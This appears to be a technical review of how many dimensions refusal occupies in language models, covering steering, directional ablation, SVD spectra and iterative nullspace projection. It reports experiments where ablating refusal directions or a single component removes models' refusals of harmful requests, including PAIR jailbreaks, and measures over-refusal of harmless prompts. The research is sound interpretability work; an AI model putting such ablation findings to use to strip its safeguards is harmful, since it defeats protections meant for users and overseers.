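To measure the effect of adding each direction, Joad and colleagues built a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with the unmodified model refusing half of each. Adding any of the 11 directions at full strength made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Llama and Qwen mostly behaved the same way. The clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusal less in Llama and left it at about half in Qwen.

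Differences between directions can't show when nearly all refusal rates are at 100%, so it is better to compare the directions at lower strengths, matched by how many harmless prompts the model refuses. In a test of several strengths in Gemma, the directions for hate speech, crimes and XSTest reached a point where the model refused about 65% of harmless prompts and 95% to 98% of harmful ones. The directions for humanizing, indeterminate and unsupported requests needed twice the strength to reach a similar point, where the model refused 66% to 71% of harmless prompts and 95% to 100% of harmful ones. The directions therefore differ in how strongly they must be applied, but they seem to have nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, though differences are hard to detect with harmful refusals this close to the maximum.

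Many distinct directions can have this one effect if the decision to refuse depends on a single direction **w**. Suppose one of the group directions has a cosine of 0.7 with **w**. Adding it raises the component along **w** by 70% as much as adding **w** itself at the same strength, and adding more of it makes up the difference. The rest of the added vector is perpendicular to **w** and does not affect the decision. Eleven directions can therefore differ in their perpendicular parts and have rank 11, even though each affects refusal only through its component along **w**.

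Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a more general version of this argument. For small pushes, adding a vector **v** changes a model's next-token scores by approximately *J***v**, where the matrix *J* contains each score's sensitivity to each entry of the activation. If *J***v**₀ = 0 for some vector **v**₀, then adding **v** + **v**₀ has the same effect as adding **v**. Infinitely many vectors therefore produce the same output, and behavior alone cannot identify which one the model uses. The argument is even stronger for the decision to refuse, which concerns one score instead of the whole vocabulary. To first order, a single score changes along only one dimension of the space.

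Their experiments covered traits such as formality and sentiment, not refusal. For each trait they compared a difference-in-means vector with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but they produced similar scores for every trait. This is weaker support than it seems, because vectors that point in such different directions may have the same effect on sentiment only because neither has much effect.

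The perpendicular parts of refusal directions influence how refusals are worded. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for humanizing requests, every refusal in a sample of 25 cited the model's nature or abilities. When they steered along the direction for inappropriate topics, every sampled refusal cited safety or ethics. The match was weaker in Llama, where the humanizing direction most often produced safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise divides refusal directions into a shared part and a part specific to the type of refusal. Wang and colleagues found that several distinct directions control safety refusals about equally well, even though one dimension is enough to control them.

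Ablation needs a more accurate direction than addition does, because it has no strength setting that can be increased to compensate for a poor match. If a prompt's activation points along **w**, ablating a direction with a cosine of 0.7 to **w** removes only 0.7² = 49% of the component along **w**.

Joad and colleagues ablated a single direction derived from safety prompts, then tested the models on requests that Gemma had refused before ablation. Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the requests in the four non-safety groups, but at most 15% in the seven groups for unsafe content. Llama and Qwen still refused 11% to 49% in the non-safety groups, but there is no baseline for how often they refused these requests before ablation. Llama also still refused 43% of the requests in one safety group.

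Joad and colleagues conclude that the non-safety refusals rely on additional components. That may be right, but a model with a single control for refusal could produce the same result. In the toy model, ablating the fraud direction left the violence prompts above the threshold, even though refusal depends on only one coordinate.

The much greater effect of ablating a direction from all 11 groups mixed together suggested a shared component, but results in the appendix make this less clear. Ablating directions from simple mixtures, sampled five times, stopped an average of 46% of Gemma's refusals and 35% of Qwen's. The main results give 87.1% for the mixture in Qwen, which matches the appendix's figure for a direction computed from safety prompts alone. In Gemma, ablating one direction from the safety test set WildGuardMix stopped 1.8% of refusals, while ablating another from the same set stopped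 75.8%. Both directions come from the same category, so category cannot explain the gap. The choice of individual prompts evidently matters a great deal, so a weak result from one group's direction is little evidence about whether that group has its own refusal mechanism.

### Shared and specific features

Joad and colleagues also looked for sparse autoencoder features that the groups share. For each group, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 features were common to all 11 groups. Up to 106 of a group's top 1,000 features were in no other group's top 1,000. On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of many shared features and a few specific to its group.

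The overlap probably overstates how much the groups share. Most groups used the same pool of harmless prompts, so a feature that is rarely active on that pool is more likely to rank high in nearly every list. And if only a few hundred features distinguish the prompts, tied features must fill the rest of each list, and the lists would agree wherever ties were broken the same way.

The causal evidence is better. For each group, Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of the top ten features and added the result to Gemma's activations. At the highest strength, refusal of harmful prompts rose to between 71% and 100%, depending on the group, and refusal of harmless prompts rose similarly. Features chosen at random had much weaker and less regular effects.

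To interpret the features, the researchers had GPT-4 describe the prompts that most strongly activated each one. Some shared features were labeled as requests for harmful or prohibited content, for example, and specific ones as stock predictions or drawing requests. But the same feature could get very different labels from different groups of prompts. One was labeled as harmful public communications on the combined data and as requests for an unsupported medium on the capability prompts. A shared feature may therefore represent different things in different kinds of refusal.

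### How sampling noise inflates the count

Averages over a few dozen prompts are imprecise, and this makes directions look more different than they are. Suppose that the true difference between two class means has length δ, and that activations within each class vary independently in *d* coordinates, with standard deviation σ in each. With *m* prompts per class, the estimated difference has an error whose squared length averages 2*d*σ²/*m*. In two independent estimates, these errors point in unrelated directions. They add nothing on average to the dot product of the estimates, but they lengthen both vectors. Two estimates of the same direction therefore have a cosine of about

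*R* = δ² / (δ² + 2*d*σ²/*m*)

instead of 1. This number is the reliability of the estimate. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, derives an equivalent formula for estimates from two halves of a dataset and checked it by simulation in 11 settings, where it was off by at most 0.0015. In one setting, with 4,096 coordinates, 256 prompts per class in each half and δ = 3σ, two estimates of the same direction had a cosine of only 0.22.

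If five groups share exactly one direction but each estimate has a reliability of 0.5, the cosine between any two estimates is near 0.5. The participation ratio of the cosine matrix is then about 2.5 and its rank is 5, although the true value of both is 1.

Refusal directions are easier to estimate than that. Varshney measured a separation between harmful and harmless prompts of 33σ to 61σ across six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1,536 coordinates. At those separations, 32 prompts per class give a reliability between 0.92 and 0.98. Joad and colleagues also found that directions from repeated samples of 32 prompts within a group were similar, with average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, far above the 0.55 between groups. The within-group cosines are somewhat too high for hate speech and unqualified advice, because those groups have only 50 prompts each, so any two samples of 32 must share at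 least 14.

Split-half estimates make it possible to correct for the noise. The researcher divides each group's prompts into two halves, computes a direction from each half and takes the cosine *r* between them. This is the reliability of a direction from half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), converts it to the reliability of a direction from all the data. For two groups with reliabilities *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ,

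observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(*R*ₐ*R*ᵦ)

so dividing the observed cosine by the square root gives an estimate of the true one. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies the same correction to correlations between models, and *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proves that it recovers the true correlation when the errors are independent.

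Joad and colleagues' figures can be used to check the correction on real activations. Their repeated estimates of the direction for wrongly refused harmless prompts were noisier, with a cosine of 0.77 between them, compared with 0.92 for the usual direction. The observed cosine between estimates of the two directions was 0.10, which the correction raises to 0.10/√(0.77 × 0.92) = 0.12. Joad and colleagues also reduced noise by averaging the repeated estimates of each direction, and the cosine between the averages was about 0.12.

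Noise explains only a small part of the spread in either experiment. For the 11 groups, correcting for reliabilities of 0.92 to 0.98 would lower the participation ratio from 2.4 to between 2.1 and 2.3. The five harm domains have no published split-half figures and used only 20 prompts per class. If Varshney's separations carry over to Llama-2, the reliabilities would be 0.88 to 0.96, and correcting for them would lower the ratio from 2.3 to between 2.0 and 2.2. The true ratio could be even lower, because the best layer for each domain varied from 10 to 12, and comparing directions from different layers can reduce their cosine.

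The correction assumes that errors in the two directions are unrelated. This assumption fails when both directions are computed by subtracting the same harmless average, because the error in that average enters both and raises their cosine. If the groups did not differ from the harmless prompts at all, each direction would consist of its own error and a shared error of equal size, and every cosine would be near 0.5. That value is in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues reported as typical, but their repeated samples agreed too closely for noise alone to explain the result. A researcher can avoid the problem by using separate harmless prompts for the two directions in each comparison.

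## Principal components and effective rank of activation differences

Decomposing a contrast matrix with one row per harmful prompt avoids the limit set by the number of groups.

### The contrast matrix and its singular values

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, subtracts the average harmless activation from each harmful prompt's activation. With *n* harmful prompts and activations of *d* entries, the differences form the rows of an *n*-by-*d* matrix **A**, whose average row is the difference-in-means vector **r**. Other studies subtract a different harmless prompt's activation from each harmful one, which leaves the average row unchanged.

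Singular value decomposition (SVD) describes the rows with a series of perpendicular directions. The first, **v**₁, is the unit vector along which the rows' squared components have the largest sum. The first singular value, σ₁, is the square root of that sum. The second direction does the same among all directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. Together they rebuild the matrix:

**A** = σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

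Each prompt's component along **v**ᵢ is its entry in **u**ᵢ multiplied by σᵢ.

Suppose four harmful prompts give the rows (5, 1), (5, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1). The squared components along axis 1 sum to 25 + 25 + 9 + 9 = 68, and those along axis 2 sum to 4. No diagonal direction gives a larger sum than axis 1, so **v**₁ is axis 1. The singular values are √68, or about 8.2, and 2.

### Four measures of one spectrum

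Researchers call the list of singular values the spectrum, and they have several ways of turning it into a number of dimensions. All of them start from each component's share of the total:

*p*ᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Papers usually call this share the explained variance, although it is a variance only if the researcher centered the matrix first. One common count is the smallest number of components whose shares add up to a threshold such as 90%. The other measures need no threshold:

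stable rank = 1 / *p*₁

participation ratio = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

entropy-based effective rank = exp(−*p*₁ ln *p*₁ − *p*₂ ln *p*₂ − …)

If the singular values are 8, 4, 4 and 2, their squares are 64, 16, 16 and 4. These add up to 100, so their shares of the total are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The stable rank is 1/0.64 = 1.56. The squared shares add up to 0.4624, so the participation ratio is 2.16. The entropy of the shares is 1.00, which gives an effective rank of 2.72. Passing 90% of the total takes the first three components.

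If *D* singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the stable rank, participation ratio and entropy measure all equal *D*. They differ when the spectrum is uneven because they weight small components differently. The stable rank is always the lowest of the three, followed by the participation ratio and then the entropy measure, and none exceeds the ordinary rank. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) explains that one tiny extra component raises the ordinary rank by 1 but barely changes the participation ratio. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli) introduced the entropy measure as a real-valued extension of rank. Some versions of this measure compute the shares from the singular values instead of their squares, which would give 3.57 here.

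The choice of measure matters most when the spectrum has a long tail. For example, one direction might have half the total while 99 others share the rest equally, as could happen with 100 prompts that all shift the same way but also differ in many unrelated ways.

| Measure | Singular values 8, 4, 4, 2 | Half the total on one direction, half across 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first component | 64% | 50% |
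| Stable rank | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Participation ratio | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 2.7 | 19.9 |
| Components needed for 90% | 3 | 81 |
| Ordinary rank | 4 | 100 |

A single spectrum with one dominant direction can therefore yield 2, 4, 20 or 81 dimensions depending on how they are counted, so two studies that report such different numbers may still have consistent results about the model.

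### Centering removes the refusal direction

Principal component analysis (PCA) is SVD on a centered matrix. Centering subtracts the average row, which in any contrast matrix is the mean difference **r**. In the toy model, this removed the only axis that affected refusal.

In the example with four prompts, the average row is (4, 0). Subtracting it leaves (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose squared components add up to 4 along each axis. The stable rank rises from 72/68 = 1.06 to 2. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, use an identity that shows exactly what changes:

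**A**ᵀ**A** = **A**_cᵀ**A**_c + *n* **r****r**ᵀ

where **A**_c is the centered matrix. Centering lowers the sum of squared components along **r** by *n* times the squared length of **r**, which is 4 × 16 = 64 in the example. It leaves the sum along every perpendicular direction unchanged.

Centered analysis measures the number of ways harmful prompts differ from one another, while uncentered analysis mostly measures how large their common shift is compared with those differences. If the first direction lies close to **r**, an uncentered stable rank near 1 means that the shift is large compared with the differences. The stable rank is then more a signal-to-noise ratio than a count of mechanisms. Labunets finds uncentered stable ranks of about 1 to 3 in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model.

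The first uncentered direction does not have to be **r**. According to a common rule of thumb, it is close to the average row when that row is long. A condition that Kim and You derive makes this precise. If θ is the angle between the two, then

sin² θ ≤ (largest variance − smallest variance) / |**r**|²

where the variances are those of the centered rows along different directions. In the earlier toy model of fraud and violence prompts, the variances range from 0 to 36 and |**r**|² is only 16, so the bound permits any angle. The first direction is in fact the irrelevant axis 3. Kim and You suggest that the condition becomes easier to satisfy as the number of rows grows. But the squared singular values of the centered matrix also grow in proportion to the number of rows, so collecting more prompts of the same kind does not help.

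"PCA" can also refer to an analysis that keeps the refusal direction. If a researcher pools equal numbers of harmful and harmless activations and subtracts the overall average, the two class means are at **r**/2 and −**r**/2, and the difference between them contributes |**r**|²/4 to the variance along **r**. PCA on pooled activations therefore measures nearly the opposite of what PCA on a contrast matrix measures.

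Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, shows that centering greatly increases the component count in real models. Each row of the matrix was a chat model's activation on a harmful prompt minus its base model's activation on the same prompt. With 200 prompts and without centering, 12 components reached 95% of the total in Llama-3.1-8B, 17 in Gemma-2-9B and 16 in Qwen-2.5-7B, on average across layers. After centering, it took 76 to 80 components.

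Nakamura also subtracted the average shift on 200 harmless prompts instead of the average row. The counts rose only to roughly 40 to 60, since this removed only part of the average row. The first direction's cosine similarity with the usual refusal direction rose from 0.18–0.39 to 0.50–0.86. This increase largely follows from the arithmetic, because the new matrix's average row is the chat model's harmful-minus-harmless difference minus the same difference in the base model.

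### One sizeable component or two after latent adversarial training

The same spectra can seem to show refusal becoming both more and less one-dimensional. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied latent adversarial training, in which developers deliberately disturb a model's activations during safety training so that it learns to behave safely despite the disturbance. They disturbed the residual stream at layer 4 of Llama 2 7B's chat version and compared the resulting model with the default chat model and a version trained with disturbances to its token embeddings.

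The study paired 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, with 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca. It took the activation at the last token of each prompt at layer 14 of 32, computed the difference within each pair, and decomposed the matrix of differences. The stable ranks below are calculated from the study's published shares of variance.

| Model | First component | Second component | Stable rank |
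|---|---|---|---|
| Default chat model | 49.43% | 4.76% | 2.02 |
| Trained with embedding disturbances | 43.76% | 4.79% | 2.29 |
| Latent adversarial training | About 54% | About 20% | 1.85 |

After training with perturbations, the first two components explained about 74% of the variance, compared with 54% in the default model. Abbas and colleagues concluded that the training had concentrated refusal, although they had expected the perturbations to spread it over more directions.

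Stable rank is the reciprocal of the first component's share, so it fell as that share rose. The participation ratio also fell. Given the published shares and the limit of 100 components, it was between 3.7 and 4.1 in the default model and between 2.6 and 3.1 after latent adversarial training. The number of components needed to reach a combined share of 70% dropped from at least six to two. But refusal gained a dimension if we count only components with a share above, for example, 10%, since there was one in the default model and two after the training.

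The meaning of the second component is also unclear. Abbas and colleagues do not state whether they centered the matrix. If they did not, the first component probably reflects mostly the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts. If they did, the mean difference is missing from both components, and the shares describe how the pairs differ from one another. The pairs were also poorly matched. A typical harmful prompt was a request for a script to exploit software, while a typical harmless one was a request for three tips for staying healthy. The two differ in topic and format as well as harmfulness, so a component with 20% of the total could reflect any of these differences.

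The ablation experiments do not settle the question, because they removed only the difference-in-means direction. When each model's own direction was ablated, the default model still refused 20.4% of 520 harmful requests, the model with latent adversarial training 16.9%, and the model with embedding disturbances 38.1%. The standard errors are about 2 percentage points, so the first two rates are too close to support the paper's claim that latent adversarial training made the model more vulnerable to ablation of its own direction. The evidence is stronger that latent adversarial training gives a cleaner estimate of the direction. Ablating that model's direction from the default model reduced refusals to 10.8%, about half the rate left by ablating the default model's own direction. This is consistent with a larger first component, but nobody tested whether the second component affects refusal.

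### What safety fine-tuning changes in Llama 3.1

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested individual components in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They compared a model's activations on the same prompt before and after extra safety training, instead of comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. This avoids much of the variation due to topic and length.

The researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already refuses plainly harmful requests, and trained it to resist jailbreaks. The training set contained 1,300 harmful prompts, many of them jailbreaks, and 1,300 harmless ones. One version used supervised fine-tuning, with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" as the target replies. The other used preference optimization, with full refusals as the preferred replies to harmful prompts. Training lowered the average harmfulness score of replies to jailbreaks from 0.65 to 0.05.

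For each layer, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the new activation from the old one, **x**:

new activation ≈ **Wx** + **b**

The change is then (**W** − **I**)**x** + **b**, where **I** is the identity matrix. They applied SVD to **W** − **I**, which excludes a shift common to all prompts, because that goes into **b**, but includes a shift that only harmful prompts receive, because that depends on **x**. They kept the right singular vectors, which are the directions in the old activation that determine how much the new one changes, not the directions in which the activation moves.

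In the supervised version, the number of components needed to reach a given share of the total was 1 in the first ten layers for every share tested. It peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 in the last layer. With preference optimization, it kept rising through the last layer. These numbers are hard to compare with those from a contrast matrix, because the singular values of **W** − **I** reflect how strongly the formula responds to each direction, regardless of how much real prompts vary along it. The fit may also have been underdetermined, because activations in this model have 4,096 entries and 2,600 prompts with one activation each cannot determine a unique **W**. Many matrices would fit the data perfectly, and their spectra could differ.

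Pan and colleagues interpreted the individual components by tracing each one back to the words in the prompt that contributed most to it. At layer 14, the first component responded mainly to harmful subject matter. The second responded to words that set up a fiction, such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and the fifth to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks. The sixth responded to prompts that combined an imaginary scenario with an instruction to begin the reply with cheerful agreement. PAIR, a method in which another language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request, often produces such prompts.

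They then removed components from the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated replies:

- Removing the first component at layer 25 eliminated the refusals that the model had learned in fine-tuning.
- Removing the sixth component at layer 14 stopped the model from refusing PAIR prompts, but it continued to refuse other kinds of jailbreak.
- Removing most of the smaller components, but not those closely correlated with harmfulness, changed the activations' position along the dominant component and lowered the refusal rate.

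General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, rose from 6.59 to at most 7.32 in these experiments and had been 7.10 before the extra training. The selective effect on PAIR prompts is good evidence that the sixth component has a specific role, although removing random directions for comparison would have strengthened it.

Pan and colleagues conclude that several directions jointly control safety behavior. Their results are also consistent with smaller components at layer 14 detecting particular kinds of jailbreak and feeding into one dominant direction by layer 25. In that case, the estimate would depend on what is counted, with several dimensions for detection at layer 14 and possibly only one for control at layer 25.

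### Variation unrelated to refusal

Most contrast matrices compare different prompts rather than a prompt with itself, so differences in topic, length and format also affect the spectrum. Subtracting individual harmless prompts instead of their average lowered the stable rank in the toy model, where all the extra variance lay along one axis, but it raises the stable rank when the variance is spread thinly over many directions. Suppose |**r**|² is 50 and the harmful and harmless activations each have a total variance of 25, spread in this way. With the harmless average as the baseline, the first component's share is about 50/75, or 67%, and the stable rank is 1.5. With individual harmless prompts, the share falls to 50/100, or 50%, and the stable rank rises to 2.

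More closely matched pairs reduce this problem. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) compares refusals of harmful prompts with compliant responses to different harmful prompts from the same subcategory. Since both prompts are harmful and similar in topic, the activation differences should reflect refusal more than topic or harmfulness.

Formatting can add as much to the measured dimensionality as topic does. Direct comparisons of a chat model with its base model usually give the chat model the prompt inside a chat template and the base model plain text. When Nakamura gave both models the template, the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell by a factor of 3.9 in Llama, 2.0 in Gemma and 2.2 in Qwen, so much of the apparent dimensionality of safety training had come from the template.

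### The number of prompts and the cut-off

An *n*-row matrix has a rank of at most *n*, or *n* − 1 after centering, so 100 prompts can never reveal more than 100 dimensions. Soft counts are also too low when there are few prompts. For a centered matrix with many dimensions and rows of similar length, a formula from Chun and colleagues gives

1 / measured participation ratio ≈ 1/*n* + 1 / true participation ratio

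when the researcher records every entry of the activation. A true value of 50 would appear as about 33 with 100 prompts, and a true value of 500 as about 83. The bias comes from terms in the calculation that multiply a row by itself, and Chun and colleagues correct most of it by averaging only over combinations of different rows.

If each row is a noisy average, such as one over several wordings of a request, the noise raises the participation ratio, as it did for the group directions. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) deals with both biases by computing the ratio from two separate halves of the data.

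Repeating the analysis with fewer prompts is a simple way to check whether the component count depends on sample size. At a middle layer of Llama, Nakamura needed 9 components to explain 95% of the variance with 50 prompts, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200. In Gemma the numbers were 12, 22 and 24. The count had nearly leveled off by 100 prompts, but at 50 it was only about half its value at 200.

The choice of prompts affects the stable rank even when there are enough of them. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) shows that part of a matrix can have a higher stable rank than the whole. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a stable rank of 2. Adding the row (3, 0) lowers it to 11/10 = 1.1, although the rows still span two dimensions. A few prompts with unusually large activation differences can therefore make refusal look one-dimensional, and excluding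 them can make it look higher-dimensional.

The choice of threshold is also arbitrary, and it can change the count. Nakamura found that lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% reduced the count at the middle layers of Llama and Gemma to 1. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) did the same kind of count on the directions of probes for different types of harm. At 95%, these directions had an effective rank of 1 in all but one layer. A second set of probes, trained after removing what the first set had found, had an effective rank of 1 in every layer at 84% but in none at 95%.

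The number of directions can also be a design choice rather than a measurement. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026), a defense against attacks that write the start of the model's reply, keeps enough directions to reach 90% for refusal but always exactly one for harmfulness. It derives these directions from words such as "sorry" and "illegal", not from activation differences. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* uses the mean difference and three leading singular vectors, and fixes this rank of four before its further experiments. A rank of four may work well in practice, but choosing it is not evidence that refusal has four dimensions.

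### Comparing a spectrum with chance

A 90% threshold does not distinguish real structure from random variation, because even pure noise has a first component. Researchers address this with null baselines, computing the same spectrum on data with the structure in question removed.

Shuffling the harmful and harmless labels is a poor baseline for uncentered spectra. Swapping the two prompts in a pair reverses the sign of that row, but squared components do not depend on sign, so every singular value stays the same however many pairs are swapped. An uncentered spectrum of paired differences therefore does not distinguish between harmful prompts all shifting activations the same way and half of them shifting activations the opposite way. The difference-in-means vector would be long in the first case and close to zero in the second.

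Shuffling labels across the whole dataset changes the spectrum but doesn't remove all of the real difference. With classes of equal size and the average of the shuffled harmless group as the baseline, the mean squared component along **r** still includes about |**r**|²/4. In the toy model, it would fall from 16 to about 4. Shuffled labels are better for testing the length of the difference-in-means vector, because they show how long it would be by chance alone. For the spectrum, a cleaner comparison is a matrix of differences between two random sets of harmless prompts, which keeps variation in topic, length and format but contains no difference in harmfulness.

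In 1965, the psychologist John Horn introduced parallel analysis, which addresses sampling noise by comparing the spectrum with those of random matrices of the same size. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) analyzes a version that shuffles each column of the real matrix separately, which keeps every column's values but destroys the relationships between columns. The researcher keeps only components whose singular values exceed those of the shuffled matrices.

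Suppose the activation difference for each of 100 prompts has two equal entries, and each column of entries averages zero and has squares that sum to 100. The squared projections then sum to 200 along the diagonal and 0 perpendicular to it. Shuffling one column breaks the match between the entries, and both sums become roughly 100. The first component exceeds this shuffled baseline and the second does not, so parallel analysis correctly finds one dimension.

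The method cannot test the refusal direction itself. Shuffling a column does not change its average, so every shuffled matrix has the same average row, **r**, as the original, and an uncentered analysis would compare the refusal direction with copies of itself. The researcher therefore has to center the matrix by subtracting **r** from every row, and the test can then count only the components that remain. Dobriban proves that, in certain high-dimensional models, the method reliably finds large components but misses smaller ones. This happens because shuffling preserves the overall size of the data, including what the large components contribute, which raises the threshold that smaller components must exceed.

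Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, instead randomly flip the sign of each matrix entry. They developed the method for data in which some entries are noisier than others, where shuffling columns can fail badly. Random signs also cancel the average row, so the comparison could include the refusal direction. Their guarantees assume the noise is roughly symmetric around zero.

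A component that passes any of these noise tests is probably real, but it may still represent topic or format. Nakamura therefore repeated the analysis with two contrasts unrelated to safety, English versus French and questions versus statements. In Llama, these contrasts needed about 32 to 35 components to explain 95% of the variance, compared with 12 for harmful prompts. In Gemma, they needed about 31 to 37, compared with 17. All of these numbers are small for spaces of more than 3,500 dimensions, so a low effective rank is not specific to refusal. Ablating the second component in Llama had almost no effect on how often the model refused, so a component's place in the spectrum does not determine its importance either.

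## Removing directions until a classifier fails

A spectrum ranks directions by how much activations vary along them, even if the variation is unrelated to harm. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) finds only directions that help a classifier tell two groups of prompts apart. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to remove protected attributes, such as gender, from a model's representations. Other researchers have since used the number of directions it removes to measure how many dimensions a concept has.

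### The procedure

The researcher labels each activation, for example as harmful or harmless, and then repeats a short cycle:

1. Fit a linear classifier, which scores an activation **x** by **w** · **x** plus a constant.
2. Remove the component of every activation along **w**, with the same formula as directional ablation.
3. Fit a new classifier to what remains.
4. If the new classifier beats chance, return to step 2. Otherwise, stop and count the removed directions.

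The activations with no component along **w** form its nullspace, which gives the method its name. The final number is the iterative erasure count.

The researcher has to check whether accuracy has fallen to chance on prompts that the classifier did not train on. With 700 prompts and activations of 4,096 entries, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training prompts would stay near 100% long after the real signal was gone.

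### Why one-step erasure needs fewer directions

A rank-one edit is enough to hide a two-way label from linear classifiers. Mean projection makes this edit by removing the difference-in-means direction, while LEACE chooses the edit that changes the activations least. INLP may remove dozens of directions on the same data because it removes the classifier's direction, which is usually not the difference-in-means direction. A good classifier also uses coordinates on which the classes do not differ, if they help it cancel noise.

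Suppose *S* is a prompt's harmfulness and *N* is an unrelated property, such as its length. Both are independent standard normal variables, and a prompt counts as harmful when *S* is positive. The activation is (*S* + *N*, *N*). Harmful prompts average about (0.8, 0) and harmless ones about (−0.8, 0), so the difference in means lies along the first coordinate. That coordinate alone predicts the label with only 75% accuracy, because *N* adds noise. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives *S* exactly, so the best classifier uses the direction (1, −1) and makes no errors.

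| Edit | What remains of (*S* + *N*, *N*) | Best accuracy afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | (*S* + *N*, *N*) | 100% |
| Mean projection | (0, *N*) | 50% |
| LEACE | (*N*, *N*) | 50% |
| INLP, one direction | (*N* + *S*/2, *N* + *S*/2) | 65% |
| INLP, two directions | (0, 0) | 50% |

LEACE computes *S* as the classifier does and subtracts all of it from coordinate 1, where it came from. INLP instead subtracts *S*/2 from coordinate 1 and adds *S*/2 to coordinate 2. This leaves half of the signal, mixed with more noise, and a new classifier detects it. INLP therefore counts two directions, although one-step erasure needs only one.

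The extra steps may do little besides general damage. In an experiment cited by Jin and colleagues, Pantea Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that once a single targeted projection has hidden a label, further INLP steps can act much like projections along random directions.

### The same information with a different count

Jin and colleagues prove a general version of this example. The label is the sign of *S* and the features are (*S* + *aN*, *N*) for some number *a*. INLP stops after one direction when *a* = 0 and after two for any other value of *a*. Adding a multiple of coordinate 2 to coordinate 1 converts any version into any other, so all of them hold the same information. In every version, a single linear coordinate is enough to read the label, and the minimum guarding rank, the rank of the smallest edit that hides the label, is one.

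The proof compares the direction of a least-squares classifier's weights, (1, −*a*), with the direction of the covariance between the features and the label, (1, 0). Removing the classifier's direction eliminates this covariance only if the two directions coincide, which requires *a* = 0. Otherwise, activations still correlate with the label along the remaining line, (*a*, 1). The next classifier's direction lies along that line, and removing it leaves no dimensions. Adding a ridge penalty of strength λ, which favors small weights, does not help, because the weights become proportional to (1 + λ, −*a*) and still do not point along (1, 0).

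How much signal the first removal leaves depends on *a*. Without a penalty, the best linear predictor can afterward explain this share of the label's variance:

(2/π) *a*² / (*a*² + (1 + *a*²)²)

The share is about 0.13 for *a* = 1 and 0.006 for *a* = 0.1. The exact count is two in both cases, but most practical stopping rules would return one when *a* = 0.1.

The theorem covers a procedure that uses least-squares classifiers, makes each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones, and stops only when the weights are exactly zero. Refusal studies tend to use logistic classifiers and stop at an accuracy threshold, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. In this example, though, a logistic classifier would give the same count, because (1, −*a*) is the only direction that classifies every prompt correctly, and removing it leaves only one line.

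Simulations by Jin and colleagues show that the gap can be much larger. They built eight-dimensional features with a target that depends on two of the dimensions. When they only rotated the features, removing one direction at a time gave a count of two. When they stretched some directions at least three times as much as others, the count was all eight in every trial.

Another simulation used a practical stopping rule, four-dimensional features and a two-dimensional target, and removed two directions per step. With 4,000 examples and *a* = 0, the procedure stopped after one step in all 20 runs. When *a* = 1, it took an average of 5.75 steps, with a cap of eight. Counting two directions per step gives 11.5 directions in a four-dimensional space. The count can exceed four because the procedure did not force new directions to be perpendicular to earlier ones, so it partly removed the same directions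 again.

The count of two in the example doesn't depend on stretching the coordinates. It arises in a model's own coordinates whenever an irrelevant property overlaps with the direction that carries harmfulness, so the count depends on how the irrelevant variation is arranged as well as on harmfulness. There is still some reason to prefer a model's own coordinates to stretched ones. Most language models rescale each activation by its length before a layer uses it, and stretches change that length while rotations preserve it. Stretching the residual stream is therefore more likely than rotating it to change what the model does.

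### Twenty-two directions for an instructed refusal

The count of 22 for refusal comes from *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, by Ananya Malik and Mai ElSherief. They took 350 questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and paired each one with two instructions. One was "You are an assistant that refuses to answer" and the other was "You are an assistant". They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each input and ran INLP with a logistic classifier until its accuracy fell to chance. They did the same for five other instructed behaviors, which they call personas, and obtained these counts at layer 20:

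| Instructed behavior | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer | 22 | 26 |
| Using emoji | 22 | 27 |
| Writing in capitals | 22 | 35 |
| Responding as an Indian assistant | 20 | 33 |
| Responding in Chinese | 23 | 36 |
| Being frustrated | 18 | 28 |

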